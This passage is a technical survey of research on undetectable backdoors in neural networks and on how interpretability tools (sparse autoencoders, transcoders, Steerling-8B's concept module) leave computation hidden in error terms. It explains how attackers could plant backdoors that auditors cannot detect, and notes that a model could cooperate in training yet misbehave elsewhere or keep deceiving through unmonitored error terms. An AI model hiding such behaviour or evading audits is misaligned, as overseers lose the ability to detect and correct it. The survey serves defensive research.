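*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a weakness in the backdoor for random Fourier features. Without the key, an outsider can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. The backdoor is still provably undetectable, but the key gives its holder no advantage. The outsider's attack must also work about as well on models of this type that have no backdoor, since otherwise its success rate would be an efficient test for the backdoor.

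Their own theorem is stronger in one respect, because it limits even tests with unlimited computing power. It requires three things of the network:

- The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that training never changes, and it compresses n inputs into a much smaller number m of outputs.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

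The attacker chooses the random matrix together with a secret vector z of +1s and −1s, so that adding z to any input x hardly changes the model's output:

M(x + z) ≈ M(x)

Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without z can efficiently find any pair of different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The key holder's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m), while the chance of telling the backdoored model from one without a backdoor exceeds guessing by roughly √(m/n). If the layer compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 outputs, these expressions equal 2^100 and 0.1, leaving out smaller factors. The backdoor is therefore not perfectly hidden, and a simple test based on the sum of the squared weights achieves a detection advantage of about √(m/n).

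Bogdanov and colleagues also tried the attack on small matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The secret vector produced outputs of size about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.03 to 0.13. However, they planted a much stronger backdoor than the theorem allows at this size, so the statistical guarantee does not cover these matrices. They think efficient tests would still fail to detect it, but have not proved this.

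This kind of backdoor makes the model treat two different inputs as the same. It does not let the attacker choose an output, but such a collision could still defeat a filter that should distinguish the inputs.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to models trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates the model before releasing it. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist, an attacker who controls the model before it is obfuscated can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

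The theorem requires the honest models to be obfuscated too, because otherwise obfuscation alone would identify the attacker's models. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have ordinary reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But the technique remains far too inefficient for real networks, according to both Bogdanov and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues.

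An attacker can hide a signature in the least significant digits of a numerical input, but text has no such digits. To extend the backdoor to language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a steganographic function, which hides a message inside natural-looking text.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A client may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts correctly on 85% of inputs, with the errors scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which is very likely to be correct even if the program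 always gets x + y wrong when given it directly.

Their theorems apply the same idea to classifiers and models that predict numbers. The attacker may build the model in any way and choose the input on which it fails. The defender needs only query access and a model that is accurate on average, which a small labelled sample can confirm. The security guarantee assumes that the task's correct answers lie close to a function of a known simple type. The paper covers linear functions, polynomials, and a class of "Fourier-heavy" functions that includes shallow decision trees and functions of a few input bits.

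When the correct answers are close to linear, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the suspicious input and extrapolates from its answers. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, and the defender needs no labelled examples. But the basic method can multiply the model's ordinary errors by a factor proportional to the number of variables. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no defence of this type works for every data distribution. There is no reason to think the correct behaviour of a language model is close to one of these simple functions.

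### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who inspects the model and a particular input together. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an honest function f from a known class.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class, which must disagree with f on x* but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
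4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

The random choice of the trigger restricts the attacker. Without it, the attacker could exchange the roles of the honest and backdoored functions, and no defence would work. With it, the highest probability of success that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

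where Θ hides a constant factor and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender learns a fresh function from samples of the model's behaviour and checks whether it agrees with the model on the suspicious input. A class with a small VC dimension rarely contains a function that differs from f on a random input and almost nowhere else.

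Christiano and colleagues prove that any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable when defenders have realistic computing power. They also prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An attacker can then change a circuit's output at one random input, and no efficient defender can tell that the circuit was changed noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger.

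If the model is a small decision tree and all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up. This works because an exception for very few inputs requires a long chain of conditions, and ordinary inputs rarely reach such a deep leaf. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses the way the model computed its answer.

### Backdoors made only with poisoned data

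Many attackers cannot edit weights or choose random seeds, but can insert mislabelled examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that these attackers can install only trigger rules that an efficient algorithm can learn, because a training run that installs a rule from labelled examples has learned it. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the run and obtain a model that recognises triggers about as accurately as the backdoored model does.

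A secret key doesn't help this attacker, because a white-box defender can read a key in the input, and a key in the weights can only have arrived through the labels. The theorem applies to any architecture but requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor will act on. It doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or random numbers, or who design the training inputs around the secret, so it doesn't rule out the signature and random-feature backdoors.

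Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender still needs correctly labelled triggers, which are hard to obtain if the attacker makes them rare. Reconstructing a rule is also a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor. So poisoned backdoors are easier to handle in principle, but mainly after someone has collected examples of the bad behaviour.

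### Inferences for a model with a dense bypass

Nobody has proved a version of these theorems for models with a readable part and a bypass, so any implications for such models are inferred. They depend mostly on whether the bypass can compute anything nonlinear.

| Result | Nonlinear side channel | Purely linear channel |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | Carries over if the channel can outweigh the readable part | Does not carry over: the channel can deliver a signature but not check it |
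| Random-feature backdoor (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | Carries over if the channel is a random-feature network | Does not carry over: it needs a cosine or ReLU |
| Collision backdoor (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Carries over if the channel meets all three conditions | Carries over if the matrix is random, frozen and compressing, with whole-number inputs |
| Obfuscation backdoor (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Carries over if honest developers also obfuscate the channel | Does not carry over: a few queries recover the whole matrix |
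| Reconstruction of poisoned rules (Kaneko) | Carries over | Carries over |

Suppose a classifier adds a readable score s(x) to a side-channel score b(x) and answers "yes" when the total is positive. If s(x) always lies between −C and C, an attacker can build the signature backdoor by making the side channel output 2C or −2C whenever the input contains a valid signature. The model then gives the attacker's chosen answer, whatever the concepts indicate. On every input without a valid signature, the model behaves as before.

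Narrowing the side channel doesn't prevent this, because a single number can carry the override, however much computation produced it. Restricting what the channel can read or compute is more useful. If it reads only 20 binary inputs, for example, an auditor can test all roughly one million combinations.

The defendability theorem supports the same conclusion. A linear classifier with 1,000 binary inputs has a VC dimension of 1,001. If the attacker may change one answer in a million, VC × ε is about 0.001, so, up to the constant factor, detection should nearly always succeed in the random-trigger game. Linear classifiers are also efficiently learnable, so the defence is practical. But if the side channel can compute any polynomial-size circuit, the model as a whole is not efficiently defendable. The attacker can leave the readable part identical in the honest and backdoored versions, so studying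 it does not help the defender.

The collision theorem is the only white-box result here that applies to a linear map by itself, but the linear skip of a skip transcoder doesn't meet its conditions. W_skip has as many outputs as inputs, researchers fit it to data, and its inputs are real numbers. Even if the matrix were compressing, real-valued inputs would let anyone use linear algebra to find a direction that it maps to zero, so a secret vector would give no advantage. The theorem would better fit a concept model whose side channel starts with a fixed random projection of pixel values.

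A linear skip can still take part in a signature backdoor by copying the signature to later layers that check it. When an auditor fits sparse tools to those layers, the signal marking a valid signature will be zero on all the data the auditor can generate. Like the rare signal t in the earlier example, this signal is unlikely to get a latent, so it will probably appear in the error term when the trigger arrives. The steps of the check vary on ordinary inputs and might get latents, but the auditor could not tell from their labels which input passes.

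An auditor who has found the signature check can at least monitor it while the model runs, because a valid signature turns on an override that stayed off throughout testing. Obfuscation would prevent this monitoring.

### Whether a readable part narrows the attacker's room

A readable part limits where an attacker can rely on the white-box proofs. Those proofs compare a backdoored model with honest models that have random or obfuscated weights, and a trained sparse part with meaningful latents has neither. The attacker would therefore need a bypass made of random features or obfuscated code, and a client can refuse both. Refusing them removes the mathematical guarantee that a backdoor will stay hidden, but an auditor may still fail to find one in an ordinary trained bypass.

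A large enough score from the readable part can also stop the backdoor from changing the answer. In the random-feature construction, the key reverses the sign of every feature. If the readable part contributes s to the score and the bypass contributes b, the total changes from s + b to s − b, assuming that the small change to the input does not affect s. The answer changes only if b is larger than s in absolute value. With s = 3 and b = 1, the score falls from 4 to 2 and the answer stays "yes". With s = 3 and b = 5, the score falls from 8 to −2 and the answer becomes "no".

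A designer could use this by capping the size of b. No backdoor confined to the bypass could then change a decision on which the readable score exceeds the cap. This works only if the bypass feeds directly into the final sum, because in a deep network a later layer can turn a small signal into a large one, as the unit ReLU(8t − 6) did in the earlier example.

Readable structure might also support a mechanistic defence like the one for decision trees, but Christiano and colleagues describe an obstacle that Thomas Read found. In the example, a formula should output 1 only when its last two input bits are both 1. An attacker wants it to output 1 in one other case, when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. The simplest way to write the altered formula includes a component that is active on only one in 2^(n−1) random inputs, where n is the number of input bits, so an auditor could look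 for it. But an equivalent formula spreads the exception over many steps, and each of its gates receives every possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs. Searching for rarely active components would therefore miss the exception, even though every gate is simple and visible.

These constructions all need an adversary with cryptographic knowledge and control over more than the labels. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network is hard to read in a looser sense. They study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that cooperates in training and misbehaves elsewhere. They note that nobody picks the trigger at random for such a model, so their positive results may not apply. However, the developer would have the full training history,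 which the defender in their game lacks.

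## What the reconstruction error of trained models contains and does

The proofs about backdoors describe what a capable attacker could hide. To learn what ordinary training leaves in the bypass, researchers can fit a dictionary to a trained model and study what it fails to reproduce. Measurements on open language models show that this error has a lot of structure, and experiments that remove it show that performance on some tasks depends on it, so an auditor can't safely ignore it as random noise.

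### How much of the error is predictable

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error of published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each activation h, they computed the error e = h − ĥ and measured how well a linear function of h could predict it. They fitted each function on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest.

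A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, although the fit was weaker in the first and last few layers. Outside the earliest layers, the token's identity, the activation's length and the number of active latents were all much poorer predictors.

Concepts missing from the dictionary would produce this pattern. Suppose a dictionary lacks latents for two concepts whose directions are at right angles, and each concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, 2 for the first and 3 for the second. The error's squared length is then 4 when the text contains only the first concept, 9 when it contains only the second, and 13 when it contains both. A linear probe that detects the two concepts can predict the squared length by adding 4 if the first is present and 9 if the second is. The probe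 could not predict the size of the error if the error were noise unrelated to the activation.

Dictionaries of different sizes also fail on the same passages. In Gemma 2 9B, a larger dictionary's error on each token was roughly a constant multiple of a small dictionary's error on that token. If a small dictionary has unusually high error on a passage, an auditor should expect a larger one to have unusually high error there too.

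To learn what the error contains, Engels and colleagues also predicted the whole error vector e, using a matrix B fitted so that Bh ≈ e. This explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance. The share fell as dictionaries became wider or allowed more latents to be active at once.

The linear map captured directions that the dictionary mostly fails to represent, so its predictions can't be explained by SAEs slightly shrinking everything. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, and a linear map could predict the lost length. But if shrinkage were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

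### Missing concepts and faults of the tool

The matrix B divides the error into two parts:

linear part = Bh

nonlinear part = e − Bh

A concept without a latent should appear in the linear part of the error, because its missing contribution is a linear function of the activation. The dictionary itself could cause the nonlinear part, just as the earlier two-latent dictionary caused jumps in its error. The journal version of *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes calling this kind of error "introduced error".

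Engels and colleagues compared the two parts in several ways, mainly in Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionary, same number of active latents | Shrinks | Roughly constant in middle layers |
| Variance unexplained by a new SAE trained on this part | About 54% | About 59% |
| Interpretability of the new SAE's latents | About 5 percentage points higher | About 5 percentage points lower |
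| Contribution to the model's loss | In proportion to its size, or slightly more | In proportion to its size |

The first row is the best evidence for dividing the error into linear and nonlinear parts. A wider dictionary can learn more concepts, and as it does, the linear part shrinks. The nonlinear part hardly changes, so if the trend continues, widening the dictionary will never be enough to remove it. The pattern is less clear outside the middle layers, where the nonlinear part also shrank somewhat.

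Engels and colleagues also tried keeping the dictionary's directions but using a slower search to pick the best combination of latents for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part of the error almost unchanged.

The second and third rows give weaker support. The new SAE did worse on the nonlinear part, as expected if that part contains fewer missing concepts. But it captured about 41% of the variance there and 46% in the linear part, so the difference is one of degree. The outputs of SAEs on neighbouring parts of the network also predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so some of that error depends on earlier computation that a dictionary can describe.

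To measure the effect on loss, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus one part of the error. Each part restored about as much of the model's performance as its size suggested. Leaving out the nonlinear part therefore hurts performance, but this result doesn't show where that part comes from. Adding it back would improve the loss whether it restored a concept missing from the dictionary or cancelled a distortion the dictionary had introduced into ĥ.

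These figures are all shares of variance or averages over ordinary text, so a rare signal would barely affect them. The signal t from the earlier example, which is on for one token in 10,000, would appear about 25 times in 247,000 activations. The figures also come from dictionaries fitted to models after training. A model such as Steerling-8B trains with its error term in place and might use it differently.

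Engels and colleagues suggest that future SAEs could include a low-rank dense side channel for the directions that are hard for dictionaries to learn. The channel must be low-rank because an unrestricted one could copy the whole activation. Even with this restriction, it would reduce the error by moving part of it into another unlabelled channel.

### When a smaller error is the more harmful one

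Variance unexplained can misstate how much behaviour the dictionary misses, as the rare signal t showed, even though both parts raised the loss in proportion to their size. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that two dictionaries with the same total error can preserve different information for later layers to use.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested whether the variance an SAE leaves unexplained indicates how badly its latents' separate effects predict what happens when several change together. It used six SAEs for the same site in Gemma 3 1B. The tasks were copying, subject–verb agreement and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Variance unexplained was almost useless as a guide, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.03 with the study's two measures of prediction error for each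 task. A direct measure of how well the separate effects combine did better, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.43.

Other dictionaries reproduce less of the activation and more of the model's performance. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, started from the fact that much of the residual stream at any layer comes from earlier layers with little change. They fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from one selected layer to the next, and trained the later SAE only on what the map failed to predict. The later activation is then rebuilt as

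ĥ_later = A ĥ_earlier + c + the later SAE's output

The matrix A is dense, but it acts on the earlier reconstruction, so whatever it passes on has already gone through latents. This makes it different from a linear skip that reads the original activation.

In Pythia 1.4B, ordinary SAEs explained 82.3% to 90.2% of the variance, depending on the number of active latents, and ReSAEs explained 78.0% to 86.4%. But when Poduval and colleagues replaced four layers with reconstructions computed from clean activations, ReSAEs gave a lower loss than ordinary SAEs at every setting. With 320 active latents, the ReSAE loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model.

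In a harder test, each SAE receives activations that earlier replacements have already altered. In Pythia, ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs with 160 or 320 active latents, but worse with very few. In Gemma 2 9B, which Poduval and colleagues tested only with 160 active latents, ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 and ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.59 to 2.37. However, ordinary SAEs were usually better in Pythia at removing a misleading cue from a classifier without damaging the rest.

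Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar split for the linear skip. Instead of training a transcoder, they kept only the most active neurons of an MLP and discarded the others. On its own this was a poor substitute, so they trained a matrix to correct the output y of the remaining neurons, and then tried adding a skip from the MLP's input x:

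ŷ = W_recon y + b

ŷ = W_recon y + W_skip x + b

In the first version, W_recon only changes the direction in which each active neuron writes, so this version isn't a bypass in the relevant sense. It left much more variance unexplained than a transcoder but came closer to the original model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Adding the skip reduced the unexplained variance in every model they tested but didn't improve the KL divergence.

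In this arrangement, the skip mostly reproduced variation that made no difference to the predictions. That result doesn't hold for every design, since Paulo and colleagues found that a skip roughly halved the loss that a transcoder added. A skip's effect depends on what the sparse part beside it can do, and the two results probably differ because the transcoder was missing something useful, while the corrected neurons already supplied most of what the predictions needed.

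Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in late layers, over half of all transcoder latent activations came from latents that closely matched a single neuron. These latents accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix describing how small changes to the input alter the output. The agreement was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The remaining latents reached only about 0.05 by themselves, and fewer of them reappeared when training started from a different random seed.

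A transcoder can thus reproduce an MLP's outputs fairly well and still respond differently from the MLP when something changes, and its error on ordinary text won't reveal this. But some important computation clearly does reach the latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the latents that match known arithmetic neurons cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### The share of influence that starts in error nodes

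Circuit tracing gives another estimate of how much the error matters, through the error nodes in its graphs. To compare these nodes with latents, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every direct effect in the graph and scale the inputs of each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these direct influences, the influence over paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

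where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on.

Their best results came from a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. With 10 million latents, 80% of the direct inputs to important nodes came from latents or prompt words. Only 61% of the total influence on the output ran entirely through latents and prompt words, and the other 39% involved error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, 78% of the direct inputs came from latents or prompt words, and error nodes were involved in 63% of the total influence.

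The two measures differ because the unexplained share compounds with each step. A chain of steps counts as explained only if no error node supplies any part of it. Ameisen and colleagues give average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer graphs and 3.7 for the ordinary transcoder graphs. If 80% of the inputs are explained at each step, a path of 2.3 steps is fully explained about 0.80^2.3 ≈ 60% of the time. For the ordinary transcoders, with 78% explained at each step, the figure is 0.78^3.7 ≈ 40%. Both are close to the measured values. Long chains of reasoning will therefore tend to depend on the error more than short ones, even if each layer's dictionary is equally good.

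The cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% in the 18-layer test model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it averaged 21.7%, even with 30 million latents. An auditor who looked only at the 11.5% figure would have underestimated the error's share of influence by a factor of three.

The 39% isn't the share of behaviour that would disappear without the error. It is calculated from absolute values, so effects in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so they get full credit for anything they pass on, including information that latents supplied at an earlier layer. The method also freezes the attention patterns, so the figure leaves out how the model selects which earlier tokens to read.

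To check the calculated influence, Ameisen and colleagues removed latents and measured how much later latents changed. The calculated influence had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. This supports the measure for latents, but it could be less accurate for error nodes, which are dense vectors that may combine many concepts.

### Comparing the error with random damage

A more direct test is to run the model on the reconstruction alone and see how its predictions change. Wes Gurnee did this with GPT-2 small in 2024. For comparison, he also moved each activation as far as the reconstruction had, but in a random direction. Reconstructions of the residual stream shifted the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random changes did, measured by KL divergence, which suggests that the error there is not a harmless leftover. For attention outputs, the ratio was smaller,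 between 0.9 and 1.7.

Gurnee called the errors "pathological" because they seemed to lie in the directions to which the model was most sensitive. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap but argued that the comparison with purely random steps was unfair. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A random step is equally likely to go in any direction, so much of its length lies in directions the model hardly uses.

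They replaced it with a step along the difference between two other activations:

d = x₁ − x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are either real activations from unrelated text or random vectors with the same averages and correlations as real ones. An earlier realistic baseline moved the activation under test towards another one, which partly erased its original content. The new baseline avoids this, and compared with it, the reconstruction error no longer looked unusually harmful. The two had nearly equal effects in layer 6, though the match varied considerably between layers.

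The better baseline removes the evidence for a special fault in SAEs, but an error whose effect is no larger than the baseline's can still matter. If activations are sums of meaningful directions, so is the difference between two of them. An error that matches the baseline therefore has about as much effect as replacing some of the model's information with information from another text.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These SAEs had large reconstruction errors, but the errors changed the predictions little until Lee and Heimersheim scaled them up to a length of about 50. The average distance between two real activations in that layer was about 82. An SAE's error can therefore be large but have little effect on the model's predictions, which is another reason not to judge the error by its size.

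### Removing the error from a working circuit

Changes in predictions over ordinary text don't show which abilities depend on the error. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked at one ability at a time in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia 70M, a very small language model, and the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance. They then treated latents and errors as separate parts of the model that they could remove independently.

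Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the difference between the two log-probabilities gives a score m. To find the parts responsible, they estimated how much m would change if a latent or error took the value it has in a matching sentence with a singular subject. The parts with large effects form a circuit C. They tested the circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average value and calculating its faithfulness:

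F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every part fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 parts of a circuit accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. But when they removed the residual stream's error terms, performance fell sharply and did not recover, however many latents the circuit included. Removing the errors of the MLPs and attention layers did less damage. This makes sense, since removing an MLP's error affects only one layer's contribution, while removing the residual stream's error affects the sum of everything so far and cuts the path that carries information past each layer.

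In the opposite experiment, Marks and colleagues left every error term in place and removed only a few parts of the circuit, and the model lost the ability entirely. The error was necessary for good performance in this task, but it didn't contain a second, complete mechanism that could replace the latents.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, from an AI Safety Camp project, followed this up in the larger Gemma 2 2B. It tested the model on sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which should continue with "go", not "goes". Removing the residual stream's errors again destroyed the model's performance.

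The researchers also found a weakness in the faithfulness score. If the model barely prefers the right verb, the denominator is close to zero and the score can take extreme values. For example, if m(M) = 0.6, m(∅) = 0.5 and m(C) = 0.8, then F is 3, as if the circuit explained 300% of the behaviour. They therefore kept only the 16,433 of the 50,538 sentences on which the model strongly preferred the right verb.

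After this filtering, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 parts fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half the sentences and failed almost completely on the others. The researchers selected their circuit by a slightly different method than Marks and colleagues did, so the fall doesn't directly correct the earlier figures. But it shows that an average can make a circuit look mostly complete when it misses the mechanism in half the cases.

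They used the filtered sentences to investigate what the errors do. When they fixed the residual stream's errors on the final word at their averages in all but the last two layers, faithfulness was 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important latents around layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the error's contribution therefore seems to reach the answer through labelled latents in later layers. Someone monitoring layer 18 could see that the subject is plural, even if the steps that established this were hidden in the error.

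Those steps also seem to be spread over many layers. Removing the errors of a few neighbouring early layers did little harm, but removing them from layers 11 to 18 together reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. The researchers suggest that the model builds up the "plural subject" concept gradually, through intermediate steps that no single layer's dictionary captures. They couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that the dictionaries repeatedly miss some ordinary concept. Ablations can also understate a part's importance, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for its loss.

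A serious objection to reading these results as evidence of hidden information is that, without its error, a reconstruction may be unlike any activation the model normally produces, and later layers may fail for that reason alone. Restoring the error would then help only by returning the activation to its normal range. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives this objection some support. Small changes to a real activation usually have almost no effect on GPT-2's output, but activations assembled from SAE latents lacked this stability, even when their statistics resembled those of real ones.

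The objection can't explain everything. When the researchers replaced a sentence's error terms with those from its counterpart with the other grammatical number, the model shifted towards the other verb form. A term that only kept activations within their normal range would not favour either form. The errors must therefore carry some information about the subject, although abnormal activations may still cause part of the damage when the errors are removed.

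Researchers could separate the two effects by removing the whole error and then restoring its linear and nonlinear parts one at a time. Distortion by the dictionary would be the more likely cause if the nonlinear part alone repaired the circuit, while missing concepts would be more likely if the linear part did.

### Changing the latents while the error stays in place

Developers who want to suppress a behaviour usually change the latents and leave the error alone, because removing the error would damage the model. This can work well. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. People then inspected the latents it used and removed those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its answers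 that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Any information about gender left elsewhere, including in the errors, therefore had little influence on the answers.

That experiment measured the classifier's behaviour on ordinary inputs, without any attempt to restore the gender cue. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that behaviour suppressed in the latents, including safety-relevant behaviour, could be restored, mostly through the reconstruction error.

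This result bears more directly on goal-relevant computation than most of the other evidence on the error, which concerns grammar or average prediction loss. It shows that the error can carry such computation, but not that ordinary training puts it there. If an auditor switches off a latent labelled "deception" and the model then answers honestly, that is good evidence that the latent contributes to deception. It is much weaker evidence that the model can no longer deceive, because the error is still in place and may be enough to support deception.

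## How much of the output passes through the bypass in models built to be interpretable

Unlike researchers who fit a dictionary to a finished model, developers who train the readable parts and the bypass together have some influence over how much of the computation ends up in the error term. They can discourage the model from relying on the bypass, then measure how much of its output still comes from there. In Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, concepts supply about 88% of the output by the developers' own measure. But three-quarters of those concepts had no names during training, and the figure can stay high even when the error term determines which word the model produces.

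### The three parts of a Steerling-8B output

Guide Labs released the model in February 2026, after training it on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Most of it is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers. Normally, a transformer's final activation h goes straight to a matrix W, which gives every possible token a score, and a higher score makes a token more probable. Steerling-8B has a concept module in between, which Madsen and colleagues describe as a sum of three vectors:

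h = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is the contribution of 33,732 known concepts. Guide Labs compiled the list before training by having a language model tag 6.6 million documents and then grouping the tags. Each concept has a learned direction, which the module multiplies by a number between 0 and 1 according to how strongly the concept seems to be present.
- û is the contribution of 101,196 unknown concepts. They have the same form but no labels, so training determines what they represent.
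- ε is the error term, h − k̂ − û.

In later training, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones can contribute to each token, so 80% of the contributing concepts are unnamed. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that people can try to name an unknown concept afterwards by checking which words its direction makes more likely. In this respect, the unknown concepts are more like SAE latents than the supervised concepts of a concept bottleneck.

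Because the final step is linear, the score of any token y splits into three contributions:

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y is the row of W for that token. The split is exact but, like adding back an SAE's error, it doesn't force anything through the concepts. An earlier design was stricter. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a module that passed on only k̂ + û. The released model has the error term because small trial models performed worse without it.

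### How training discourages use of the error term

During training, the developers applied dropout to the error term, randomly setting it to zero so that the model couldn't depend on it. The dropout rate was 10% in the main training stage and 30% in the two later stages.

They also add a loss that trains the unknown concepts to absorb whatever the known ones leave over:

‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖²

Here k̂_true is the known part computed from the correct concept labels. If the model predicts those labels correctly and û reaches its target, the error term is zero. But this loss adjusts only the part of the network that computes û. It shrinks the error by moving the error's content into unnamed concepts, and does not increase the share that named concepts carry.

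Another loss penalises linear dependence between k̂ and û to stop the unknown concepts from repeating the known ones. A linear penalty can miss combinations of concepts, such as the XOR of A and B in the earlier example. The measured dependence also rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the developers trained the model to follow instructions, so the two parts overlap more in the version that answers users' questions.

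The known concepts are labelled reasonably well, though not perfectly. Given one text that contains a concept and one that doesn't, the model gives the concept a higher value on the first about 96% of the time, according to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). Madsen and colleagues also asked a language model to compare each concept's label with the words its direction promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 a match with minor noise.

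Extra information can also leak into the known concepts. In the main stage, the developers often replaced the model's guesses about these concepts with the correct labels, which keeps the language-modelling objective from causing this leakage. They phased this out in the second stage because no labels are available when people use the model. After that, only the loss on the concept labels counteracts the leakage.

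### The share of the output credited to concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the role of the concepts with a figure they call Concept Contribution:

Concept Contribution = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The average over predictions on text the model didn't see in training was 0.851 after the main stage, 0.876 after the second stage and 0.893 after instruction training. Several things changed between the first two measurements, including the dropout rate and the limit on active concepts, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

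To see how the figure changes with scale, they trained a series of smaller models and fitted two curves to the results. One depends only on training compute C, the total number of arithmetic operations:

m(C) = e − A · C^(−β)

The other depends separately on the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

m(P, D) = e − A_P · P^(−α) − A_D · D^(−β)

In both, e is the level that Concept Contribution approaches as models grow without limit. R² is the share of the variation among the small models that the curve explains.

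| Curve | R² | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Measured | Eventual level e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 0.496 | 0.915 | 0.876 | 1.000 |
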